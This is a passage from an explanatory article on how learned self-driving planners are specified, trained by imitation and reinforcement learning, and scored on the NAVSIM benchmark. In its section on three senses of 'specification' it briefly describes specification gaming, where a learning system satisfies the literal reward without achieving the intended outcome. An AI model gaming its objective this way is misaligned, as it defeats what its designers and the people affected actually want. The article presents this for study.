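# Training self-driving cars by imitation and then reinforcement learning: what the car is in effect told to do

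## What is a learned driver asked to do, and where is that written down?

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. For a long time engineers wrote the rules by which the computer chose its path, but many systems now learn to choose it. A neural network (a large adjustable function that engineers fit to data) first copies recorded human driving, then improves through trial and error in simulation. Engineers add safety rules during training or afterwards. No one writes out in full what the car should do at a junction, beside a cyclist or behind a stopped bus. Its instructions are spread across several technical decisions, some of which hardly look like instructions.

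### One left turn, from camera to wheel

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used public test for learned driving systems. In this test, the system receives images from eight cameras, distance measurements from five laser sensors, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation goal of left, straight or right. It needs the goal because the same view of a junction calls for different actions depending on the route, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

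The *policy* is the learned function that turns this observation into an action or a planned path. In NAVSIM it produces a path, which is a sequence of future positions and headings covering the next four seconds. Ten times a second, a conventional controller, which is not learned, calculates the steering and acceleration that keep the car on the path. On a real road the policy would replan the path repeatedly during the turn, so that the car could still stop if an oncoming driver sped up.

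The policy gets its skill from two kinds of training, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. *Imitation learning* is any method that trains a policy to reproduce the behaviour in *demonstrations*, which here are recorded drives. In *behavioural cloning*, the simplest version, the network predicts from each observation what the recorded driver did next. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one half of its system this way. Its imitation loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, measures how far the planned path lies from the human one in position and heading.

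*Reinforcement learning* does not need a driver to copy. The policy tries out behaviour and receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two methods by the role of a human expert, who evaluates the machine's behaviour in reinforcement learning and demonstrates the task in imitation learning. In driving research, a formula usually replaces the human evaluator, because a person cannot score millions of simulated turns.

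### Three senses of "specification"

Researchers use the word *specification* for the job of conveying to a machine what its designers want. A 2018 post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, and ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop adopted that division. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines three senses of the word. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description that matches the designers' wishes completely. The *design specification* is what they build into the system, usually an imperfect proxy for those wishes. The *revealed specification* is the behaviour that people observe once the system is in use.

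For the left turn, the ideal specification would require the car to enter on green, give way to oncoming cars and to people on the crossing, and take a gap that a sensible driver would take. It would also have to cover a dead traffic signal, a police officer waving cars through, and an ambulance two streets away. The list has no natural end, so nobody has finished it. The design specification is finite and consists of a particular set of recordings, a loss, a reward and a set of rules. The revealed specification is what the car does at actual junctions.

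The three specifications can differ in several ways. Lian and colleagues reproduce a scene from NAVSIM's recordings in which a human driver in Las Vegas turns left against the traffic light. A policy that copied that turn would satisfy its design specification but violate the ideal one. If a policy had only faultless turns to copy and still stopped in the middle of the junction, it would violate both. Reinforcement learning adds the danger of what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call *specification gaming*, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

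Learning from demonstrations spares the designer of a self-driving car from having to define a sensible gap in traffic, which is a real gain. But somebody still chooses which drivers the car learns from, and that choice is part of the specification. Rudner and Toner present the method as one that circumvents specification problems, which is only partly true for driving. In their own example of a recruitment tool at Amazon, the training examples served as the specification, whether or not anyone thought of them that way. The tool learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, and it marked down résumés with words such as "women's".

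A learned driver's design specification sits in four places.

| Place | What it settles | In the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of demonstrations | Which drivers, cities and situations count as examples | The recorded left turns, including any against the light |
| Imitation loss | What counts as close to the recorded driver | With a plain distance loss, a metre of error towards the kerb costs as much as a metre towards the oncoming car |
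| Reward | Which outcomes earn points, and how they trade against each other | How much progress across the junction is worth, compared with a wider safety margin |
| Checks | Which paths the car may not carry out, whatever the policy proposes | Reject a path that cuts across an approaching car, and brake |

Engineers can apply the checks in training or leave them to a separate component in the moving car.

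### From ALVINN to today's planners

Learned driving goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network for road following that Pomerleau (1989) built at Carnegie Mellon University. It took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a direction of travel. Pomerleau trained this first version on simulated road images. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) then reported that the network could learn from a human driver's responses in under five minutes and drive a converted Chevy van at up to 20 miles per hour. Engineers traditionally built self-driving systems differently, with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and often with hand-written rules in the planner. Guan and colleagues credit this design with clear objectives for each module but fault it for brittle connections between them, because a perception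 module tuned to detect objects well may not give the planner what it needs. PilotNet (2016), which learned from human driving to steer from camera images, became the modern reference point for that approach. Conditional imitation learning added the turn command, and UniAD (2023) organised detection, mapping and prediction around the final plan. Hand-coding is still in use. Many learned planners keep structured intermediate stages and safety filters, and researchers now commonly score learned planners with a formula from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner from 2023.

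### How driving is scored

The easiest way to test a policy is *open-loop*, which means judging it against a recording that does not react to it. Researchers long did this by measuring the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. Under this measure, a safe path scores badly if the human took a different safe path. A policy also needs very little skill to score well on easy roads. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular dataset, involve trivial straight driving, and *NAVSIM* reports that a network with no view of the road reached state-of-the-art distance errors on that dataset by extrapolating the car's own motion.

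In *closed-loop* testing, the policy's own actions determine what happens next, so a small error can carry the car into a situation that no recording covers. This is much closer to driving, but it takes much more computation because the simulator has to produce new camera images for wherever the car ends up. Many simulators simplify the traffic with *log replay*, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, so a replayed lorry does not brake if the car pulls out in front of it.

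NAVSIM is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The policy plans a four-second path from one real observation, and a simulated car then follows that path through replayed traffic. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes this as closed-loop log replay, while *S2Planner* (2026) stresses that the planner doesn't run again during the four seconds. Only the controller gets feedback as the car moves, so the test is open-loop for the policy.

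The result is a number between 0 and 1, the Predictive Driver Model Score or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car hits nothing, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user. Some collisions do not count, among them those in which the tested car is standing still.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves it.
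- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed, with full knowledge of the scene, finds safely possible.
- TTC (time to collision) drops from 1 to 0 if at any moment the car, continuing at its present speed and heading, would hit something within a set time.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within limits.

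Suppose PDM-Closed finds that a car could safely cover 20 metres of the left turn in four seconds. A path that covers 18 metres, but passes so close in front of an oncoming car that its TTC score is 0, gets (5 × 0.9 + 0 + 2) / 12, or 0.54. A path that lets the oncoming car go by first and covers 12 metres gets (5 × 0.6 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.83. A car that does not move gets (0 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.58. A path that ends in a collision with the oncoming car gets 0, however smooth and fast it was.

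The ordering is sensible enough, with the patient turn scoring highest. But the weights give a near miss at full progress the same score as standing still, 7/12, a trade-off that no traffic code contains. *NAVSIM* defends the weights as robust because the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their ranks when all the terms counted equally. That is reassuring about rankings of whole systems, but it has less bearing on a single choice between two paths, where the weights can decide which path scores higher. A policy learns from such choices when PDMS serves as the reward.

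*NAVSIM* acknowledges that PDMS has no term for traffic lights or stop signs, so none of the four scores would change if the light were red. This gap also affects the demonstrations, because *NAVSIM* used the same score to pick its scenes. It dropped scenes in which the human driver scored under 0.8, as well as easy scenes in which a car holding its speed and heading scored over 0.8. A human who runs a red light smoothly, without hitting anyone, can pass that filter.

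Human drivers average 94.8 out of 100 on the standard test set. They lose almost nothing on collisions, road edges, margins or comfort. They lose points mainly for driving too slowly, making 87.5% of the maximum progress estimated using PDM-Closed. *NAVSIM* (2024) reported 84.0 for TransFuser, an established learned system. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for its camera-only planner, nearly the human average.

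These averages are means of per-scene scores, and *S2Planner* warns against putting averaged subscores back into the formula. For TransFuser, doing so would give about 80, four points below its true result, because its failures tend to occur together in the same scenes.

Version 2 of the benchmark, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe, fills several of the holes. Its Extended PDMS, or EPDMS, multiplies in driving-direction compliance (DDC) and traffic-light compliance (TLC), and it averages in lane keeping (LK) and two comfort terms, history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC):

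EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

The patient left turn on a red light now scores 0, unless the human in the recording also ran the light. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes a filter that counts each subscore as 1 wherever the human broke the same rule. Cao and colleagues introduced this filter so that labelling errors and reasonable manoeuvres, such as briefly swinging into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, would not lower the score. They concede that it may hide real failures. In a scene like the one from Las Vegas, the policy would lose no points for running the light, because the human ran it too.

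Version 2 also gives the policy a second test. After the four-second path, it must plan again from artificial camera views, rendered in advance for places where the car might have ended up. Other vehicles now react to the tested car, though pedestrians still move as recorded. A view's weight falls steeply with its distance from the end of the planned path. With the settings given in *CodeWAM* (2026), a view 10 centimetres away has a raw weight of 0.95, and a view one metre away has 0.007. The score for the scene is the first-stage score times the weighted average of the follow-up scores, so a good plan followed by a poor recovery scores poorly overall.

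Cao and colleagues tested how well such scores predict closed-loop results for 83 planners. Distance from the human path predicted almost nothing. A single-stage score accounted for about 70% of the variation in the results, and the two-stage version for about 80%. Both the scores and the closed-loop results came from simulation, and they claim no correlation with driving on real roads.

PDM-Closed, which receives the true positions of everything around it, led the public leaderboard for version 2's hard scenes in March 2026 with 56.6. The best learned planner, from the same family as the one that scored 94.6 on version 1, reached 54.5. An EPDMS also depends on which scenes it covers. Lian and colleagues report 87.9 on the ordinary test set, where only the first stage applies. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting scores this way and want them to come from the official leaderboard, because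 small differences in set-up, such as whether the human filter is on, can change the result.

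## What does copying human drivers specify?

Behavioural cloning, the usual first stage of training, has a much narrower standard than PDMS or EPDMS: the policy should give the highest possible probability to whatever the recorded drivers did. As a formula, training looks for the policy π that maximises

log π(a₁ | o₁) + log π(a₂ | o₂) + … + log π(aₙ | oₙ)

where oᵢ is what the car observed at one recorded moment, aᵢ is what the driver did at that moment, and π(a | o) is the probability the policy gives to action a after observation o. The logarithm turns a long product of probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute. As Santana notes, the formula treats the recorded moments as independent of one another, although consecutive moments of a drive plainly are not.

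Suppose the recordings contain 100 approaches to an amber light that look identical to the car's sensors. The driver braked in 70 of them and carried on in 30. If the policy brakes with probability p, its score on these approaches is 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), which is highest when 70/p = 30/(1 − p), or p = 0.7. The same holds for any number of options, because the average loss is the sum of the drivers' own variability, which no policy can reduce, and a measure of the difference between the policy's probabilities and the drivers', which is zero only when the two are the same. A perfect clone therefore takes each action with the same probability as the recorded drivers did.

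The policy doesn't have the drivers' reasons for carrying on. Some of the 30 may have had a lorry close behind them, some may have been late for work, and a couple may have been looking at a phone. If the sensors pick up the lorry, the policy can learn to treat those cases separately. The sensors don't record lateness or phone use, so those cases merge into a general 30% tendency to carry on. As Santana points out, cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, in which case the merging would do little harm. With ordinary drivers, the 30% includes good judgement and lapses in unknown proportions.

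Engineers also have to decide how the car uses the probabilities. Given the same demonstrations, a car that chooses its actions at random according to those probabilities drives on at 30% of such lights, while a car that always takes the most likely action brakes at all of them.

Even the "recorded action" can be a reconstruction. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, used logs of where the cars had been. The researchers had to calculate the steering and acceleration that would have produced that motion in a simplified model of a car, then trained the policy to copy those values.

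### When the average of two good paths is a bad one

Steering and acceleration are continuous, and a widely used loss for them is the squared distance between the policy's output and the driver's action. Minimising this loss is equivalent to the cloning objective if drivers' actions are assumed to follow a single bell curve of fixed width around the policy's output. The log-probability of an action a is then a constant minus (a − μ)²/2σ², where μ is the output and σ the width, so maximising it means minimising the squared error. The output that minimises the expected squared error is the mean of drivers' actions in that situation.

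Training a policy to minimise mean squared error against recorded drivers favours their average path, which can be dangerous. Suppose a large branch has fallen in the middle of a wide one-way street. Half the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. A policy that plans the left-hand path matches half the drivers exactly and misses the other half by 3 metres, so its mean squared error is (0 + 9)/2, or 4.5. A policy that drives straight into the branch is 1.5 metres from every driver's path, so its error is only 2.25. If 70% of drivers go left, the error is lowest at 0.6 metres left of centre, where a car nearly two metres wide still hits the branch.

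If the network also learns the width of the bell curve, the curve widens to a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, but its peak is still over the branch.

The remedy is an output that can have several peaks, which researchers call *multi-modal*. One version divides the possible actions into a list and gives each a probability, so the policy can put half on the left-hand path, half on the right-hand path and none on the branch. Another version adds together several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. Two curves, each 0.2 metres wide and centred on one of the actual paths, give every recorded drive about six times the probability density that the single wide curve did, so the cloning objective favours them over the single curve.

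The car still has to pick one path and stay with it. A planner that sampled a new path every tenth of a second could keep switching between left and right until the car reached the branch.

### Two planners and a pedestrian

Multi-modal outputs fix the averaging problem, but a deeper one remains, because distance from the human path doesn't measure how dangerous an error is. Suppose two planners are tested on 1,000 scenes. Planner A is 0.3 metres off the human path in every scene and does no harm. Planner B has a much lower average error, 0.003 metres, because it follows the human path exactly in 999 scenes, but in the remaining scene it is 3 metres off and hits a pedestrian.

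| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each scene | 0.3 m in all 1,000 | 0 m in 999, 3 m in one |
| Mean distance | 0.3 m | 0.003 m |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Pedestrians hit | 0 | 1 |

B is ten times better than A by squared error and a hundred times better by plain distance. Squaring gives large errors more weight, but not nearly enough to put A ahead. The two planners would tie if the loss used the third power of the distance, and A would score better with the fourth.

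Raising the error to a higher power would be the wrong fix, because it would penalise a 3-metre deviation in an empty car park as severely as the one that hit the pedestrian. A planner with zero error everywhere would be safe wherever the human was, but no trained network achieves that. Which errors remain therefore depends on the loss, and a rare, fatal error adds very little to it.

Weighting the scenes fixes this more directly. If the pedestrian scene counts just over ten times as much as each of the others, A comes out ahead. But someone then has to decide which scenes should count more.

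### Choosing the drives

The choice of whose driving to record changes what the car is trained to do. Suppose a company's own test drivers brake for 90% of a certain kind of amber light and private car owners brake for 60%. If each group supplies half the recordings, a perfect clone brakes 75% of the time. If the company's drivers supply three quarters, it brakes 82.5% of the time. The mixture may not match any driver in either group.

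The same goes for instructions to the drivers and for the later cleaning of the recordings. Drivers who know that passengers will rate them may brake earlier than drivers who are paid by the trip. An engineer who deletes every drive with hard braking, reasonably assuming it is bad driving, also deletes recordings of drivers stopping for a child. NAVSIM's filter on human scores carries the same risk whenever the score doesn't reflect how good the driving was.

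The demonstrations in Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* covered more than 100,000 miles driven by a fleet in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The study labels these drives "expert" but does not report what the drivers were told to do. To find difficult segments, the researchers trained a classifier on about 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative human-labelled examples. It predicted whether one of Waymo's planners, placed in the same scene in simulation, would have a collision or a near miss. A segment therefore counted as difficult if the planner would probably have handled it badly, whether or not the human driver found it hard.

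With the same objective, a cloned policy performed differently depending on which segments it was trained on. On the unselected test set, it collided or left the road in 4.35% of scenes after training on all the segments, 3.64% after training on the hardest tenth, and 6.85% after training on the hardest hundredth. The researchers take the last figure as a sign that imitation needs large amounts of data to learn driving preferences. The hardest hundredth held 40,000 segments, compared with 400,000 in the hardest tenth. Too little data and too few ordinary drives probably both contributed, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

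Tesla's public account from the same period was much less detailed. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reported Musk's claim that version 12 of the company's driving software learned from videos taken by customers' cars. Musk said that it had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with "basically none". He also said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, which implies that Tesla sorted its recordings by quality, but he did not define "mediocre". Because there was no line of code for stop signs either, Tesla had to train the car to obey them, as regulators insisted. In a system like this, the criteria for keeping a drive partly replace the deleted code, and outsiders can't read those criteria.

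### Looking for the goal behind the driving

A developer might try to work out what drivers wanted instead of copying what they did. A goal would also apply in situations that nobody recorded, and a car given the goal could in principle pursue it better than the drivers had. Whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour, *inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal.

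Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the central difficulty in inferring a reward from behaviour, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything fits any driver, because every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains in its account of their work. More plausible rewards are harder to rule out. A driver who slows to 20 miles per hour outside a school may care about children, the speed limit, a camera or the car's suspension. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, a method they called a heuristic.

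Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) uses driving as an example of a task where people find it hard to write down how to trade one aim against another. Their method assumes that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as metres travelled and seconds spent close to another car. If the learner's average total for each feature equals the driver's, both earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore do as well as the driver without anyone finding out what the driver wanted, provided the designer has listed every feature that affects the driver's reward.

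Many different policies can still match the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice by taking the most evenly spread distribution of paths that matches them, so that the model adds no preference of its own. In that distribution,

P(path) is proportional to exp(θ · f)

where f lists the path's feature totals and θ the weights, so θ · f is the path's reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path whose reward is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. Researchers call such a driver *noisily rational*: better options are more common, and mistakes become rarer as they become more costly.

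Ziebart and colleagues tried this with more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or "too cyclic". Excluding cyclic trips also helps specify what the model learns, since a taxi going round in circles may be looking for a fare. On trips kept back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for the fastest route. This is decent evidence that a learned reward can capture real preferences about roads, though choosing a route is far simpler than steering through traffic.

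*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) offers another explanation for the unpredictable part of a driver's choices. It assumes that drivers always choose the best option and only seem random because an observer cannot see everything that matters to them. The mathematics of the 2008 model is a special case of this approach. The same detour can therefore count as a mistake or as a good decision made for a hidden reason, depending on the model.

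### Matching the driver without a reward

If the aim is only to drive as the humans drove, it may be unnecessary to infer a reward from their driving first. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that if the search allows any reward, with no preference for simple ones, a policy trained on the reward it finds will visit the same situations and take the same actions as the expert, equally often. The policy will therefore also copy the expert's faults.

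Their method, known as GAIL, aims for the copy directly. It trains two networks in alternation:

1. The current policy drives in a simulator and produces pairs of situations and actions.
2. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell these pairs from pairs in the human recordings. Its output D is the probability that a pair came from the policy.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that D falls, which means that its driving becomes harder to tell from the recordings.

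Training by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) has succeeded when the discriminator can do no better than chance at telling the policy's driving from the humans'. Behavioural cloning checks the policy's actions only in situations that the humans reached. GAIL also penalises the policy for getting into situations that humans rarely reach. This matters a great deal once the car is driving itself, because its own actions then affect which situations it meets next.

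Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. On one task, a reaching arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The experts were policies trained on known rewards, so the tests show how well GAIL copies a consistent expert but little about how it handles human lapses. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, later applied GAIL to recordings of real drivers, to populate simulators with realistic traffic.

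GAIL needs a lot of simulated practice because the policy learns only by trial and error how its actions affect D. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016) added a *forward model*, a function that predicts the next situation from the present one and the action. Because the function is differentiable, training can calculate how a small change in steering now would alter D several steps later. With four demonstrations, this version, usually called MGAIL, scored 3,670 on a simulated hopping robot, compared with 3,614 for GAIL and 51 for cloning. Its final score is only slightly higher than GAIL's, and its main advantage is that the policy needs less practice.

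The method depends on an accurate forward model. According to *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), errors in that model can bias training until it fails to converge. A single car's motion is fairly easy to write as equations, which helps explain why Waymo could use MGAIL as one of its comparison methods in 2022.

Researchers are still working on adversarial imitation. *Learning from Observation* (2025) surveys variants that match how the situation changes and need no recorded actions, so they suit logs that hold only positions. It cautions that matching the situations alone does not guarantee similar behaviour.

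### Separating goals from mistakes

Copying human drivers is not enough if the developer wants the car to drive better than they did. Suppose a driver passes a cyclist with 60 centimetres to spare. She may have meant to leave more room and misjudged the gap, or she may have judged it correctly and been happy with 60 centimetres. To pursue her goal without her errors, the car should leave more room in the first case and copy her exactly in the second.

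Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how severe this ambiguity is. They model a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. (The planner here is a model of a human mind, not a car's planning software.) An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

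| What the driver wants | How she pursues it | Fits the recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, prompt travel | Well, with typical human errors | Yes |
| Nothing at all | Acts this way whatever she wants | Yes |
| To do exactly what she did | Perfectly | Yes |
| The opposite of safe, prompt travel | By choosing what the planner in the top row would choose for the opposite goal | Yes |

More recordings would not help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows how the person behaves in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that the older ambiguity can be resolved for noisily rational behaviour if the observer sees the person pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. That works because the form of the person's irrationality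 is known in advance.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so no program for a pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The "nothing at all" and "exactly what she did" explanations need only a line or two more than that, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

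They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how large each human bias is and when it appears. This claim is a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments such as the fact that what people count as irrational varies between cultures. The simplicity results hold only for a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language to make any chosen explanation short.

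The theorem is less of a problem for a carmaker in practice. Nobody seriously thinks that drivers are trying to crash and failing, but we rule this out from what we know about people, and no quantity of driving logs could rule it out alone. Armstrong and Mindermann reach much the same conclusion and call their result "no reason for despair". People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so they must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. With a few of these assumptions built in, the method might be able to infer the rest from the data.

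One candidate assumption is noisy rationality, which holds that drivers choose actions with higher reward more often, but not always. If 95% of drivers give a cyclist plenty of room and 5% pass close, the 2008 model assigns the wide pass a reward about 2.9 units higher, the natural logarithm of 95/5. A perfect clone would pass close 5% of the time, but a car that maximised the inferred reward would never do so, because this modest assumption treats the close passes as lapses.

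The assumption works here because the lapse is rare. If 95% of drivers on a road go five miles per hour over the limit, the same calculation implies that they prefer to, and a car maximising that reward would always speed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that repeated, systematic errors make this kind of inference unreliable. Evans and colleagues responded by modelling particular biases, such as planning too few steps ahead, and inferring them together with the preferences. This might show that the speeding drivers misjudged the risk. It might equally show that they knew the risk and wanted to arrive sooner. The method would then have recovered their goal correctly, but the designer would still have to decide whether the car should have the same goal.

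## Why does a copied driver fail where a human would not?

However good the drivers were, a policy trained to copy them rather than to find their goal can match them closely at every recorded moment and still leave the road when it drives by itself.

Suppose a car trained by imitation travels at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) along a straight lane 3.5 metres wide. The car is 1.9 metres wide, so when centred it has 80 centimetres to spare on each side. The recorded drivers nearly always stayed within 20 centimetres of the middle of the lane.

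1. The policy makes a tiny steering error that leaves the car pointing half a degree to the left. The car now moves sideways by about 13 centimetres a second.
2. Two seconds later it is 26 centimetres off centre. Few recordings come from there, so the policy's output is less reliable.
3. The right response is to steer gently back, but the demonstrations hardly show it, because the drivers seldom needed to do it. The policy may well hold the wheel straight, as the drivers did in the most similar views.
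4. After about six seconds the wheels reach the lane marking. Almost nothing in the recordings looks like this, and the policy's next output is close to a guess.

A human who had drifted this far would notice she was nearing the line and steer back, even if she had never been in that position before, because she wants to stay in her lane. The clone has only a record of what drivers did near the middle. The situations a policy gets into through its own driving differ from those in the demonstrations. Researchers call this difference *covariate shift* ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). Open-loop tests can't detect it, because they return the car to the human's recorded position at every step.

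### How fast the errors can add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the harm from ignoring this effect can grow with the square of the length of the drive. To see why, suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every tenth of a second the car spends outside its lane. In the situations the expert reaches, the policy picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε per step. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first error.

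- Let eₜ be the chance of an error at step t in the expert's situations. These chances average ε, so they add up to Tε.
- Until its first error, the policy is in the same situations as the expert. The chance that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ.
- From then on, the extra cost is at most 1 for each remaining step, and there are never more than T of those.
- The total extra cost is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

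At ten decisions a second, a ten-second drive has T = 100. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10 decisions, so the car could spend an average of up to one second of the drive outside its lane. If the car corrected every error immediately, each error would put it outside its lane for at most one decision, and the average total would be at most Tε = 0.1 decisions, or a hundredth of a second.

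The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step, so that 10% of drives go wrong immediately and stay wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the extra cost is about 5. It still grows with the square of the drive's length, because a drive twice as long has twice as many chances of an error, and each error spoils about twice as much driving. At T = 1,000, which is less than two minutes of driving, the bound is 1,000, which the cost could not exceed anyway.

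This quadratic growth in extra error is a worst case, and many small steering errors on real roads cancel out. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which it does occur, so it isn't just a product of loose mathematics.

### Letting the learner get into trouble

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing demonstrations in the places where the policy needs them:

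1. The expert drives, and the policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and a computer records the situations it reaches. The expert may take some of the decisions in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't waste time in absurd situations.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action he would have taken there.
4. The new examples join all the old ones, the policy trains again on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats.

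In the lane example, the second round would record the car 26 centimetres off centre, and the expert would label that view "steer slightly right".

After enough rounds, the bound on the extra cost improves to about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in situations that the learner reaches during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs a second to recover, u is about 10 and the bound for the ten-second drive is 1. If even the expert could not recover, u could be as large as T, and the bound would be quadratic again, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. The expert can recover from drifting towards a lane marking but may not be able to recover from pulling out in front of a lorry, so the assumption of quick recovery is weakest for the most serious errors.

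Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The expert was a human player, and a simple controller steered five times a second from a tiny version of the screen image. A plain clone didn't improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to recover. DAgger added about one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In a second test on Super Mario Bros., plain clones often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching it and so never showed what to do when standing right next to one.

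This is awkward to do with a real car, because someone has to let a half-trained policy drive, and an expert has to label thousands of odd situations without his hands on the wheel. Developers therefore do it mostly in simulation, often with a machine as the expert.

### When copying avoids the penalty

Later theory has both improved and worsened the outlook for plain cloning. The quadratic bound assumes that we know only how often the policy errs at a single step. But the usual cloning objective, the sum of log-probabilities over a drive, measures how probable the policy makes the driver's whole sequence of actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits Foster and colleagues (2024) with showing that, under this objective, a longer drive need not make imitation any worse. If a policy's complete drives nearly always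 match the expert's, it rarely makes the first error that leads to the others.

That guarantee suits actions chosen from a list, such as words or chess moves, where a policy can match the expert exactly. It doesn't carry over to steering angles, because they are continuous. If the expert turns the wheel by 2.37 degrees, a network might output 2.36 or 2.38, but almost never exactly 2.37.

For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a one-centimetre deviation that grows by 5% at each step reaches 1.3 metres after 100 steps. Their result holds even when the system settles by itself after a disturbance and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that look alike in the demonstrations. Steering that keeps the first system stable destabilises the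 second, and the learner has too little data to distinguish them. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

A car isn't quite this kind of system, because it doesn't drift back into its lane if it is nudged out with the wheel held straight. This difference doesn't help, since the paper also proves that if the system may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth in errors. These results cover the hardest cases, though, and nobody has shown that ordinary roads are among them.

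The exponential result for stable systems applies to policies that give one smooth answer for each situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to avoid it. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time before looking again. Another is a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. In their simulation of a deliberately difficult system, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Engineers usually justify such policies by saying that they can represent several good paths, like the two ways round the fallen branch. This work suggests that they can help even when every driver would take the same path.

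Plain cloning still keeps errors under control if the expert corrects disturbances and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. This gives a driving company a reason to record some driving in which the car is off centre and the driver brings it back.

### Learning the wrong cue

Clones fail partly because the recordings contain too few examples of recovery. A clone can also fail in situations that the recordings cover thoroughly, because it has learned to predict the driver's action from the wrong cue.

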